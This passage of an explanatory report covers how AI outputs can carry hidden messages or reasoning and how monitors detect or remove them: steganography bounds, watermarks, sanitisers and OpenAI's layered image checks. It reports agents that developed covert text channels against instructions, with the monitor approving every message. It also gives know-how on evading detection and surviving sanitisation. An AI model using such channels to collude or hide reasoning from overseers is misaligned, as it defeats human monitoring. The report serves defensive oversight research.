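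Anthropic has trained Claude to turn its own internal activity into readable text, using what it calls natural language autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses data and then tries to rebuild the original from the compressed version, which in this case is a written description.

A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies the concepts represented in a model's middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of numbers recording how a small change at one point in a network affects a later point. The lens averages these tables over many positions in a text to get one fixed conversion for each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into groups and largely discards the groups that give poor results. In their tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate ideas a model used in its reasoning.

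Lindsey writes that concern about declining monitorability makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. However, a false translation could cause a needless investigation, and an incomplete one could make a dangerous plan look harmless. For now, translations are better used alongside monitors of the text and the output than alone, for example to choose which conversations to examine more closely.

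Visual reasoning may be especially hard to translate into words. A tool might correctly report that a model is thinking about a maze and a left turn but omit the exact route, just as a caption omits the layout of a diagram. The rotation puzzles would be a better test of such a tool than the latent tokens in today's models, which are nearly the same for every question and contain little to translate. Researchers know which rotation the puzzles' ideal tokens represent, so they could check whether the translation describes it correctly.

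## Can generated images and audio carry hidden messages?

People can view an intermediate image without seeing a message that steganography has hidden in it. Finished images and audio can carry hidden messages too.

### The prisoners' problem

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the basic situation in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters but reads every one and will punish them if a letter looks like code. Encryption would give them away because it scrambles a message without hiding that one exists. They need letters that convey the plan but look innocent to the warden.

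In AI systems, an output monitor plays the role of the warden. Suppose a furniture shop tells its AI agent to keep the shop's lowest acceptable price secret, and the agent sends generated pictures of a sofa to a buyer's agent. A faint pattern in one of the pictures could reveal the price without the monitor detecting it.

### A limit on what any monitor can detect

*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* credits Christian Cachin with perhaps the first treatment of this problem in terms of information theory. Cachin compared the probabilities of ordinary and message-carrying content. Let P(x) be the probability of item x when nobody is hiding anything, and Q(x) its probability when someone is. The relative entropy between the two is

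D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum covers every possible item. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and larger the more they differ. A hiding scheme is ε-secure if its relative entropy is at most ε bits, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

This definition limits every monitor that judges only the content. Take a monitor that never flags an ordinary item, and let m be its miss rate, the share of message-carrying items it passes. The monitor sorts everything into two groups, passed and flagged. An ordinary item is in the passed group with probability 1, and a message-carrying item with probability m. Sorting can't make the two kinds of content easier to tell apart, much as a caption can't add information to a picture. The relative entropy calculated from the groups is therefore no larger than the original:

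1 · log₂(1/m) ≤ D(P‖Q) ≤ ε

The flagged group adds nothing to the left side because it contains no ordinary items. Rearranging gives

m ≥ 2^(−ε)

If ε is 0.01 bits, the monitor misses at least 99.3% of message-carrying items. If ε is 0, it misses all of them.

Accepting some false alarms helps only a little. For a monitor with recall r and false-positive rate f, the same argument gives

f · log₂(f/r) + (1 − f) · log₂((1 − f)/(1 − r)) ≤ ε

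If ε is 0.01 bits and the false-positive rate is 5%, recall can't exceed about 8%. If ε is 0, recall equals the false-positive rate, so the monitor does no better than flagging items at random.

Looking at many items together can help more, because the relative entropies of independent items add up. At 0.01 bits each, 100 pictures total 1 bit, and the lowest possible miss rate for the whole batch falls to 50%. For 1,000 pictures, it falls to 0.1%. A real monitor may still miss far more, since these figures are for the best possible monitor. If the scheme is perfectly secure, examining even a million pictures gives no evidence of hidden messages.

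The limit doesn't apply to an overseer with other evidence, such as the secret key or the model's activations. A tiny ε is also hard to achieve by altering real photographs, because nobody knows their exact probabilities. It is more realistic with a generator, because whoever controls the random numbers used to generate a picture has much more control over its probabilities.

### Why media offer more room than text

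A hidden message needs content that could plausibly have been different. A model has almost no freedom when asked for the capital of France, but when asked for a picture of Paris at dusk it can vary the clouds, the lit windows and the grain of the stone. Entropy measures this unpredictability in bits, and *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) shows that a source can hide at most as many bits as its entropy under Cachin's definition of perfect security. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves that hidden messages can approach this maximum for some kinds of source.

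The table gives rough estimates for three ordinary outputs. The hiding rates are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements.

| Content | Assumed rate | Hidden bits | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer of 200 words | 1 bit per 10 words | 20 | 2.5 bytes |
| Picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | 1 bit per 100 pixels | about 10,500 | 1.3 kilobytes |
| One minute of audio at 24,000 samples per second | 1 bit per 100 samples | 14,400 | 1.8 kilobytes |

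At these rates, the picture could hide the full text of a 200-word answer, while the written answer could hide only enough information to identify one item in a list of about a million.

Counting pixels and audio samples may overstate how much hidden data images and audio can carry, because a generator doesn't choose each pixel or sample separately. Chern and colleagues' model represents a picture with 1,024 tokens, and Qwen3-Omni uses one token per 80 milliseconds of speech, or 750 per minute. Even at one hidden bit per token, the picture and the recording would hold dozens of times more hidden data than the written answer.

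A defender can reduce the capacity of text further. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023) estimates that if another model paraphrases the text and training penalises odd wording, a language model would struggle to hide more than 3 bits per kilobyte. A 200-word answer would then hold fewer than 4 bits. But even a small capacity can be enough to do harm. The shop's agent needs only about 10 bits to reveal a price in whole dollars up to $1,000.

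### How CycleGAN hid photographs in maps

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found hidden information in the output of a network that was not designed to hide any. CycleGAN trains two image generators together. Here, one generator, F, turned aerial photographs into street maps, and the other, G, turned maps into aerial photographs. The researchers used about 1,000 of each, without indicating which map matched which photograph.

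Training rewarded two things. The generated maps and photographs had to look real to separate networks that judged them, and a picture converted to the other type and back had to match the original. The second requirement takes the form of an error that training tries to reduce:

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

where x is a photograph and y is a map. The hope behind this design was that the visible features of the map would come to represent the content of the photograph.

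A realistic map can't visibly contain everything needed to rebuild a photograph, because the same map fits many photographs with different roof colours and trees. Yet the rebuilt photographs were nearly identical to the originals. One reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof exactly, although the map showed that area as plain grey. Chu and colleagues saw this with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other sets of pictures.

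To find the missing information, they increased the local contrast in the maps. This revealed a fine texture in areas of the generated map that had looked blank. A real map treated the same way didn't have this texture.

They then added random noise to generated maps and measured how much the rebuilt photographs changed. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint for people to notice, did almost as much damage as far stronger noise. Ordinary JPEG compression also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, spread over patches of a few pixels, had little effect. G therefore got most of its information from a faint, fine-grained signal and relatively little from the roads and buildings that people see.

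To test what the signal represented, the researchers also made two copies of a photograph, each with a tree added to a different part of a grass field. They converted both copies to maps and recorded how each map differed from the original one. When they added both differences to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees. Adding one of the differences to an unrelated map didn't reliably produce a tree, so the signal wasn't a universal code for "tree".

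The two generators became a sender and a receiver without any plan or wish to communicate, because training adjusts them in whatever direction reduces the error. A visible signal would have made the maps look unrealistic, and with no signal G couldn't have rebuilt the photographs, but a faint signal satisfied both requirements. As training went on, G could also produce a chosen photograph from ever smaller changes to a map, which suggests that it was adapting to the signals from F.

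*Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019) found that later methods with the same kind of objective as CycleGAN also hid a signal in their images. It describes two changes to training that substantially reduced the hidden signal and made the results depend more on the visible picture.

The finding applies most directly to systems that reward one network for recovering information from another's pictures. A diffusion model that learns only to remove noise has no such reward. A model that draws intermediate images and later uses them to solve a puzzle comes closer to this setup, because its reward depends on what it can recover from its own pictures. Whether this kind of training produces hidden signals is an open question.

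### Undetectable watermarks

Companies deliberately hide signals in generated pictures to watermark them, for example with Google DeepMind's SynthID. A watermark that slightly changes every picture may lower quality, which gives companies a reason not to use one. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) describes a watermark meant to avoid this loss of quality.

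Image generation starts from random numbers. In one watermarking system, the provider uses numbers that look random to everyone except the holder of a secret key, who can recognise a pattern in the finished picture. If no practical program can tell watermarked pictures from ordinary ones without the key, the watermark can't have lowered their quality on any measure such a program could calculate.

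Gunn and colleagues tested this with Stable Diffusion 2.1. Standard quality scores stayed the same. An image classifier trained to spot the watermark failed to learn the task, although it quickly learned to spot every other watermark they tried. The watermark could carry 512 bits robustly, or at least 2,500 bits if nobody had tried to remove it. The larger figure is about a quarter of the estimate for a picture in the table above. A provider could use the space for a timestamp or a user's ID.

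This guarantee is weaker than Cachin's perfect security because it allows the probabilities to differ, as long as finding the difference would take an impractical amount of computing. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) states that undetectability in this sense is identical to the secrecy that steganography requires. A watermark that carries a timestamp for an investigator could also carry a stolen password for a thief. The picture would look the same in either case, and a monitor without the key could not practically find either message.

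Real versions are less secure than the theory suggests. Gunn and colleagues used settings that don't meet all the conditions of the mathematical proof, and they warn against relying on the watermark where undetectability is critical. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* that breaking the image version would take fewer than 2⁴⁶ operations, or about 70 trillion. That is within reach of ordinary computers and far below the 2¹²⁸ that cryptographers usually aim for. With some settings, their detection methods succeeded every time on pictures from Stable Diffusion.

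These results are somewhat encouraging for monitors, but the researchers were testing a published scheme that they could study. One of the detection methods also starts from a public key, which a watermarking company might release but two colluding systems would have no reason to share.

### Do AI models hide messages?

The existence of hidden channels doesn't show that AI models can use them, let alone that they do so without being asked. The evidence for each claim differs between text and images.

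| Claim | Evidence in text | Evidence in generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden channels exist | Strong | Strong |
| Models can use them when asked or trained to | Strong | Moderate, from training only |
| Models use them unprompted | Moderate, from experiments that rewarded it | Weak: one older system, and no direct test of current models |

None of the experiments used generated audio, although the mathematics applies to it too.

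*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes experiments in which language models, when asked, passed hidden messages while equally capable overseers monitored them. The models had no special training in steganography, and larger ones did better.

*The Poisoned Conversation* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for pictures. The researchers modified two open models that handle both chat and image generation, so that an unrelated picture could secretly reveal whether the user had earlier mentioned a sensitive subject such as depression. On average, the matching detector found 70% of these disclosures at a false-positive rate of 1%. The researchers supplied the hidden signal, and the models learned only when to include it. The experiment therefore shows that someone can make an image model leak information, but not that the model could devise a hidden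 message of its own. There is no known test in which researchers simply ask an image model to hide a message.

### Hiding without a request

A model may leak information without being asked to, either by accident, as CycleGAN did, or because doing so helps it succeed at a task.

In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) studied whether a model can accidentally pass a preference to another model through unrelated training data. They trained a "teacher" model to prefer pictures of one animal, such as otters. The teacher then counted simple shapes in unrelated pictures and wrote lists of numbers within a range set by the count. They trained a "student", which started as a copy of the same original model, on only those pictures and numbers. The student later chose the teacher's favourite animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than a student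 whose teacher had no such preference.

The researchers' explanation doesn't involve a code. If Δ is the change that gave the teacher its preference, and δ is the change that the numbers cause in the student, the student moves towards the teacher whenever δ is small and

δ · Δ > 0

The leak is more likely when the two models began as the same network. It matters for developers who train models on each other's output, but the preference passed through numbers, not pictures. The student also acquires the preference through training instead of reading it, so the leak isn't a message in the prisoners' sense.

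Braun and colleagues looked for accidental leaks in pictures before they modified their two models. For each of five subjects, they generated 500 pictures after chats containing a sensitive disclosure and 500 after neutral chats, using the same image prompts, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier did little better than chance with BAGEL. OmniGen2 leaked more, especially about pregnancy, but there the effect was partly visible in the pictures.

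This is reassuring about obvious leaks, but less so about hidden ones. The classifier used numbers from CLIP, which mostly describe a picture's visible content. CLIP produced similar numbers for Qu and colleagues' street scenes whatever word they contained, so it could easily miss a faint texture like CycleGAN's. The two models also had no incentive to pass information on.

*Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that did have something to gain from sending hidden messages. In a simulated cyberattack, one agent knew which of four connections was malicious but had instructions to keep this confidential. It could send a second agent only summaries of a public report, and a monitor checked each summary. The pair scored whenever the second agent blocked the malicious connection. After 60 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents chose correctly 98.8% of the time, compared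 with 25% for guessing, and the monitor had approved every final message.

To check that the wording carried the secret, the researchers swapped in summaries written for a different connection. The second agent then chose that other connection in all 160 tests. Each summary needed to convey only 2 bits, enough to pick one of four options.

With Sol as the receiver, results varied depending on which model wrote the summaries. They were almost as good with GPT-5.6 Terra, at 96.2%, but near chance with GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in three of ten games, and the monitor rejected nearly all of Claude Sonnet 5's final messages. So some current models will develop a hidden channel in text when the score rewards it, even against instructions. The monitor was at a disadvantage because it judged each summary without seeing the agents' earlier exchanges.

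There is no known equivalent test with generated pictures or sound. Pictures have more room for hidden messages than text does, but current models may have less control over fine detail in a picture than over their choice of words. They may also be unable to read such detail back, since vision-language models did badly at finding messages in Qu and colleagues' scenes. The result for text therefore doesn't establish what would happen with pictures.

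### Hidden reasoning is harder than hidden messages

Passing on a hidden message is simpler than hidden reasoning, in which a model uses innocent-looking text to work through a different problem. Hidden reasoning would especially undermine chain-of-thought monitoring, because the monitor could read every word and still miss the real reasoning.

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) tested how well models could answer an ordinary question while hiding either a list of values they had been given or the steps of a calculation they had to do themselves. With reinforcement learning, an open model learned to hide given values almost perfectly within about 100 training steps. After 760 steps, it still recorded only 69% of its own calculation correctly, where guessing would get 50%.

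The model got the first value right but was near chance from the third onwards, so it was probably working out the start of the calculation internally and then writing it down, without using the hidden text to continue. Training on worked examples sometimes produced real hidden reasoning, but this took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as hidden messaging.

The one important exception was when the ordinary question was a packing puzzle with many arbitrary choices in its answer. GPT-5.5 then got the hidden calculation right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without writing any steps. The other eight models given the same instructions failed, but the open model learned the task with training. A picture also contains many arbitrary choices, so it might be a convenient place to hide reasoning. But the model would have to look at its own picture again and recover the details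 accurately, which may be much harder than rereading its own text.

Schulz and colleagues note that nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning in a production model. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had checked Claude Opus 4.6 for this directly and found that the model solved maths problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its written reasoning. If the exact wording had carried hidden steps, paraphrasing should have disrupted them. The test covered only maths and a model that Anthropic has since replaced.

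There is less evidence on newer models. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra hides its reasoning this way, although Astra has more control over what it writes than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is weaker evidence than a paraphrasing test, because OpenAI would also see no sign if Astra hid its reasoning successfully.

Researchers could run a similar test on models that reason with intermediate images by altering the fine texture of each image, without changing anything a person would notice, and then letting the model continue. A drop in accuracy would suggest that the model relied on details people can't see, but researchers would have to rule out the possibility that the altered images had confused it.

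## Can hidden messages be detected or removed?

A monitor can look for hidden messages, which is called steganalysis, or try to destroy them without finding them, which is called sanitisation. Steganalysis works very well in laboratories but much less well elsewhere. Sanitisation slightly alters every picture so that any message in it becomes unreadable.

### How detectors find a message

Hiding a message in a photograph usually changes some pixel values slightly. A detector can look for these changes by predicting each pixel's value from its neighbours. If a pixel's two neighbours have brightness levels of 118 and 122, a simple prediction for the pixel is 120. The difference between the prediction and the actual value is called the residual. A message may shift many residuals by only one level, but in a picture with a million pixels, the detector has plenty of residuals to search for a pattern.

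To build a detector, researchers hide messages in copies of clean photographs and train a neural network to tell the copies from the originals. Many of these networks start with filters that suppress the visible scene and leave mostly the residuals.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors in *Stego Battlefield* on 12 hiding methods, seven that hid a picture inside another picture and five that hid text. The best detectors were almost perfect when the training and test pictures came from the same collection and used the same hiding method. On one collection, a network called SiaStegNet had an average F1 score of 99.7% for hidden pictures and 96.9% for hidden text, while an older detector that uses hand-designed features scored 79.6% and 58.1%.

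Making pictures look natural did little to keep hidden messages from being detected. SiaStegNet found traces of even the hiding method that changed its pictures least, with an F1 score above 99%. Detection took about 1.4 milliseconds per picture on a data-centre graphics processor.

However, these were large messages, and larger messages tend to leave stronger traces. Mallet (2026), in *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography*, examined methods that hide a picture inside another of the same size. A test using only eight numbers per picture was right up to 84.6% of the time, and an established method with many more features was right over 99% of the time. The furniture shop's agent needs to hide only about 10 bits to reveal its lowest price, so we can infer little from these results about whether a detector would catch it.

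### When the pictures or the hiding method change

People monitoring images for hidden messages don't know which hiding method a sender will use or where the pictures will come from. Sun and colleagues tested trained detectors on either a different hiding method or a different source of pictures. The table shows some of the best and worst results.

| What changed after training | Detector | F1 without the change | F1 with the change |
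|---|---|---|---|
| Picture collection (hiding method: DS) | StegNet | 99% | 3% |
| Picture collection (hiding method: RoSteALS) | StegNet | 100% | 98% |
| Hiding method, from StegFormer to DeepMIH | StegNet | 98% | 6% |
| Hiding method, from CRoSS to HiNet | XuNet | 100% | 88% |
| Hiding method, from HiDDeN to FNNS | SiaStegNet | 98% | 0% |

Half the test pictures contained messages, so an F1 of 3% means the detector found at most about 3% of them. Detectors trained on hidden pictures and tested on hidden text, or the reverse, had average F1 scores of only 10% to 30%. A lower threshold might catch more messages, but a defender would need examples of the new method to know where to set it.

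Sun and colleagues suggest that some detectors learn the residuals typical of one picture collection instead of the traces that a message leaves in any picture, a problem researchers call cover-source mismatch (CSM). *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2026) connects this problem to the field's habit of training detectors on carefully controlled datasets. The mismatch also affects video. In *H.265/HEVC Video Steganalysis Based on CU Block Structure Gradients and IPM Mapping* (2026), existing detectors became less accurate and more erratic when both the resolution and the hiding method differed from those in training.

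Newer detectors may generalise better. *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding* (2026) reports that leading detectors did no better than guessing on unfamiliar datasets, while its method scored at least 76.55% on hiding methods of various designs. The method can also recover some or all of the hidden picture, which gives an investigator much stronger evidence than a detection score. But a detector that is wrong almost a quarter of the time would produce far too many false alarms to screen ordinary traffic.

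### Why generated pictures are harder

A sender who hides a message by editing a photograph leaves a difference between the original and the copy. A generated picture may have no original to compare it with, because the sender can put the message into the random choices that produce the picture. In *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways*, Frants and Agaian (2025) add that some methods keep those choices close to their usual probabilities, and that hiding methods change quickly.

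A defender with access to the generator can still make ordinary pictures to compare with suspect ones. Telling the two apart is a harder test for a detector than telling generated pictures from photographs. Sun and colleagues' detectors easily caught CRoSS, the one diffusion-based method in their benchmark, but they may only have recognised that a diffusion model had made the picture, which would not help if the clean pictures were generated too.

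Levecque, Noirault and colleagues (2025) made the fairer comparison in *Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix*. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate one ordinary picture and one message-carrying picture from each of 20,000 prompts. The hiding method they studied was practically undetectable in the finished pictures, so they ran the generator backwards to estimate the random numbers behind each picture and calculated the overall size of those numbers. This size varied slightly less among pictures with messages (variance 4.91) than among ordinary pictures (5.50).

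The table shows the error rate of a test based on this difference. This rate is the average of the false-positive rate and the share of messages the test misses, so guessing would give 50%.

| Generation steps | One picture alone | 10 pictures together | 100 pictures together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48.4% | 45.0% | 34.0% |
| 50 | 46.4% | 40.9% | 30.0% |

A single picture gave almost no evidence, only about 0.005 bits by Cachin's measure when calculated from the two variances. Even with 100 pictures, the test was still wrong about a third of the time. The test also assumed that either all the pictures in a batch contained messages or none did, so a sender who mixed pictures with and without messages would be harder to catch. When the researchers corrected the flaw in the hiding method, the error rate returned to about 50%.

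### Destroying a message without finding it

Sanitisation can remove a hidden message without identifying the hiding method, and ordinary image processing often does the same by accident. When Sun and colleagues shrank pictures to three-quarters of their size and enlarged them again, none of the five text-hiding methods could recover any message exactly. They also uploaded ten pictures with hidden images to each of three social networks. The hidden images survived on X and Instagram, but Facebook's compression destroyed them.

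A sender who prepares for a particular platform's compression can recover part of a hidden image. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms vary their compression at random, which makes it harder to prepare for.

Adding noise is another simple option, but enough noise to destroy a hidden message may spoil the picture. Robinette, Moyer and Johnson (2023), in *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models*, used a diffusion model to repair the damage. Their system, DM-SUDS, adds noise to a picture and then uses the model to estimate the clean picture. The model has learned what pictures usually look like, so it restores the visible scene but not the hidden message.

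The researchers tested DM-SUDS on 1,000 small pictures, each with another picture hidden inside. In the table, the first number in each cell is the correlation between the visible picture and its original, and the second is the correlation between the recovered hidden picture and its original. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match. They counted a result as successful if the first number was at least 0.95 and the second at most 0.30.

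| Hiding method | Untreated | Noise only | DM-SUDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSB | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.02 | 0.97 / 0.01 |
| DDH | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.95 / 0.25 |
| UDH | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.92 / 0.39 | 0.97 / 0.04 |

Adding noise alone removed the hidden picture for only one hiding method, and it damaged the visible picture more than DM-SUDS did. *SUDS* (2023), which describes an earlier sanitiser, also found that adding noise worked only 33% of the time across different hiding methods.

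Too little noise left a hidden boat recognisable, and too much blurred the visible picture. Fewer than half of the 40 noise levels that Robinette and colleagues tried avoided both problems. On larger pictures, DM-SUDS only just succeeded against a method designed to survive JPEG compression, with a correlation of 0.30 for the hidden picture. DM-SUDS also took about two seconds per picture.

The approach also worked on sound. The researchers used three methods to hide sentences from Shakespeare's *Twelfth Night* in 250 recordings of city noises. Before treatment, a receiver could recover every bit. Afterwards, 44% to 49% of the bits were wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. The treated recordings were numerically close to the untreated ones, but the researchers report no listening test.

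### A faster sanitiser for generated pictures

Frants and Agaian designed their sanitiser for a security gateway that processes every incoming picture. The sanitiser adds a little noise, makes a small change to disrupt the reconstruction that many hiding methods rely on, and then removes the noise in one step. They tested it on 64 generated pictures containing messages hidden with a system called Pulsar. Similarity is a standard measure of how closely the treated picture matches the untreated one, with 1 as a perfect match.

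| Treatment | Messages counted as destroyed | Hidden bits still correct | Similarity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 71.2% | 1.000 | 0.3 ms |
| Light JPEG compression | 89.1% | 51.5% | 0.989 | 1.8 ms |
| Stronger JPEG compression | 100% | 50.7% | 0.967 | 1.7 ms |
| Shrinking and enlarging | 59.4% | 51.8% | 0.964 | 2.0 ms |
| Mild blur | 12.5% | 52.9% | 0.980 | 2.1 ms |
| Noise and one-step removal only | 7.8% | 53.0% | 0.997 | 27.7 ms |
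| Full gateway method | 98.4% | 51.4% | 0.994 | 82.9 ms |

The full method did well against Pulsar, but the second column exaggerates the differences. Frants and Agaian counted a message as destroyed if fewer than 52% of its bits were correct, which they say matched Pulsar's own reports of failure. Many results were close to that cutoff. Mild blur, for example, destroyed only 12.5% of messages but left just 52.9% of the bits correct.

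A message can also survive in part when nearly half its bits are wrong. If errors fall at random at a rate e, then n hidden bits can still carry up to

n · [1 + e · log₂ e + (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e)]

bits of information. Each picture held 65,536 hidden bits. With the error rates in this test, the limit is about 8,800 bits for an untreated picture and 39 bits after the full method. That is a reduction of more than 99%, but 39 bits is still more than enough for the shop's secret price if the sender has planned for the loss.

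The test was also easier than real use, because the gateway used the same diffusion model that had generated the pictures. In practice, the gateway's operator wouldn't know which model a sender had chosen. The method also needs a lot of computation. At 83 milliseconds each, processing 3 billion pictures a week would take about 410 graphics processors running around the clock, and these pictures were only 256 pixels wide. Compression is a more practical default for most services, with slower methods reserved for pictures that pass between AI agents or come from suspicious accounts.

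### Messages in what the picture shows

Sanitisation is meant to preserve the visible scene, so it also preserves any message in that scene. *Blind Visible Watermark Removal with Morphological Dilation* (Robinette and Johnson, 2025) gives the example of an orange box that can appear in the north, east, south or west of a picture. Two people could agree beforehand that each position stands for a different meeting time. Regenerating the picture with a diffusion model leaves the box where it was, so the message survives.

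Robinette and Johnson call their countermeasure "steganographic disorientation". One network finds the box, an image generator fills in the background behind it, and the system draws a new box elsewhere. A classifier identified the intended position in 100% of pictures before editing and in none afterwards. The editing barely changed three automatic scores of picture quality.

Part of the message can survive even though the classifier's accuracy is 0%. If the receiver knows that the system always moves the box, its new position rules out one of the four meeting times, which still conveys about 0.4 of the original 2 bits. Choosing at random among all four positions would convey nothing, even though the classifier would then be right 25% of the time.

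The quality scores also don't reflect the main drawback, a change in what the picture shows, because they rate how natural it looks without comparing it with the original. Moving a decorative box may be harmless, but moving a door on a floor plan would make the plan wrong. In a related test, the same editing method replaced a watermark over a baseball field with a dog. Robinette and Johnson warn that the receiver could also tell from leftover flaws that someone had altered the message.

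The system worked because its developers already knew the box carried the message. But in a picture of a living room, the message could be encoded in the number of cushions, the colour of a vase or the time on a clock. A monitor can't change every such detail without replacing the picture.

### The conflict with watermarks

An invisible watermark is also a hidden message, so a sanitiser may remove it. Robinette and colleagues say that their sanitiser, DM-SUDS, applies directly to invisible watermarks. A platform that used DM-SUDS to block secret messages could therefore erase the marks that EU law now requires providers to add.

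*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) explains that watermarks are designed mainly to survive attempts at removal, while steganography is designed mainly to go unnoticed. A strong watermark might therefore survive a treatment that destroys a fragile hidden message. But a sender could hide a message using the watermark's own technique, and any treatment mild enough to spare the watermark may then spare the message too. There are no published results for either DM-SUDS or the gateway method on SynthID, the watermark in OpenAI's pictures.

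A provider can avoid much of the conflict by sanitising the file before adding the watermark. For example, it could generate a picture of a sofa, compress it, add the watermark and then attach signed metadata describing the finished file. The watermark never goes through the sanitiser, and the model that generated the picture has no control over the final steps.

This order makes the watermarking software the last place where someone could insert a message. A watermark that can carry hundreds of bits, such as Gunn and colleagues', is large enough to hold one. The provider should keep that software separate from the model and restrict what it can write, for example to a fixed company code.

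The order is harder to maintain once the picture leaves the provider. A social network that sanitises uploads could check for a watermark first and record the result in new signed metadata. But if sanitising removed another company's watermark, the network generally couldn't restore it without that company's tools, and the new metadata would be easy to lose.

### Testing what a message lets someone do

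Hidden information usually matters because someone will act on it. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* to look for messages that leave no statistical trace. They compare a receiver, which may know how to read the hidden message, with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know how to read it.

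Both models attempt the same task with and without the suspicious content. Let I be the improvement that the content brings, measured in whatever matters for the task, such as accuracy. The steganographic gap is

Δ = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

and dividing it by the receiver's improvement gives the normalised gap:

1 − I(sentinel) / I(receiver)

Suppose the shop's lowest price for the sofa falls into one of four equally likely ranges. The buyer's agent and a sentinel each guess the range, first without the shop's picture and then with it. The results below are invented.

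| Model | Accuracy without picture | Accuracy with picture | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent (receiver) | 25% | 85% | 60 points |
| Sentinel | 25% | 31% | 6 points |

The gap is 54 percentage points and the normalised gap is 0.9, so 90% of the picture's usefulness to the buyer's agent is unavailable to the sentinel. The sentinel's small improvement might come from visible clues, such as expensive-looking leather.

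This test could work even against a perfectly secure hiding method, because it doesn't depend on knowing what an ordinary picture looks like. It could also catch the orange box, because a sentinel can see that the box is in the north without knowing which meeting time that represents.

Anwar and colleagues have tried the measure only on text. In one experiment, they trained models to use code words while tracking a coin as it was turned over. One model's accuracy rose by 52 points when it read back its own reasoning. The normalised gap was 0.92 for a sentinel that knew none of the code words and 0.29 for one trained on half of them. Giving a sentinel more time to reason also narrowed the gap, because the sentinel worked out the code more often.

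The result also depends on the task. The researchers scrambled the letters in some written reasoning but left the numbers alone. The gap was close to zero when the task was to answer the original question, but large when it was to find remarks about being tested. Similarly, an auditor who asked the buyer's agent about delivery dates would find no sign of the secret price.

### Applying the measure to pictures

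Anwar and colleagues say that an auditor using their measure must be able to show both models the same content, test their responses without real consequences, and see the effect within the test. A company that runs both the shop's agent and the buyer's agent could meet these conditions with a simulated negotiation. If the buyer's agent belongs to someone else, the company may be unable to test it. The test would also miss the effect if the buyer's agent saved the information for a later deal.

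Two models may also differ in how well they perceive pictures. A receiver that can read small print would outperform a sentinel that can't, and the gap would look like evidence of a hidden message. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several sentinels of different ability. For pictures, the auditor should first check that each sentinel can read the labels, count the objects and describe the layout.

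The auditor could then repeat the test with a sanitised copy of the picture. If the receiver's advantage disappeared, the message was probably in the fine detail, and sanitisation would be a suitable defence. If the advantage remained, the message might be in the visible scene, or the sanitiser might have been too weak. A receiver that knew about the audit could perform badly on purpose, so a small advantage wouldn't prove that the picture contained no message.

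## How should a monitor of non-text output be evaluated?

An auditor tests for hidden messages by measuring what a picture lets another model do. Most monitors look instead for violations that people can see or hear, and developers usually summarise the monitors' performance as recall. OpenAI's April 2026 test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 shows where a recall figure comes from and how it can mislead.

### How OpenAI tested Images 2.0

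OpenAI designed 3,112 prompts to produce pictures that break its policies, and had the generator draw a picture for every one, including those that a check would normally have stopped. An AI grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI counted a picture as violative if the consensus was that it broke the policy. OpenAI then recorded which violative pictures each of two layers would have caught. The prompt layer checks the request, and the image layer checks the finished picture.

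| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violative pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer only | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both layers | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
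| Acceptable or caught, out of all pictures | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Scoring both the prompt layer and the image layer on every picture that violates policy reveals more than a log of what the live system blocked. When the prompt layer blocks a live request, no picture is made, so the log can't show whether the image layer would have caught the picture. OpenAI's later test of Images 2.5 gives results by category but not by layer.

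The counts also show how much the layers duplicate each other. In standard mode, the image layer missed 12.7% of the violative pictures and the prompt layer missed 22.8%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss

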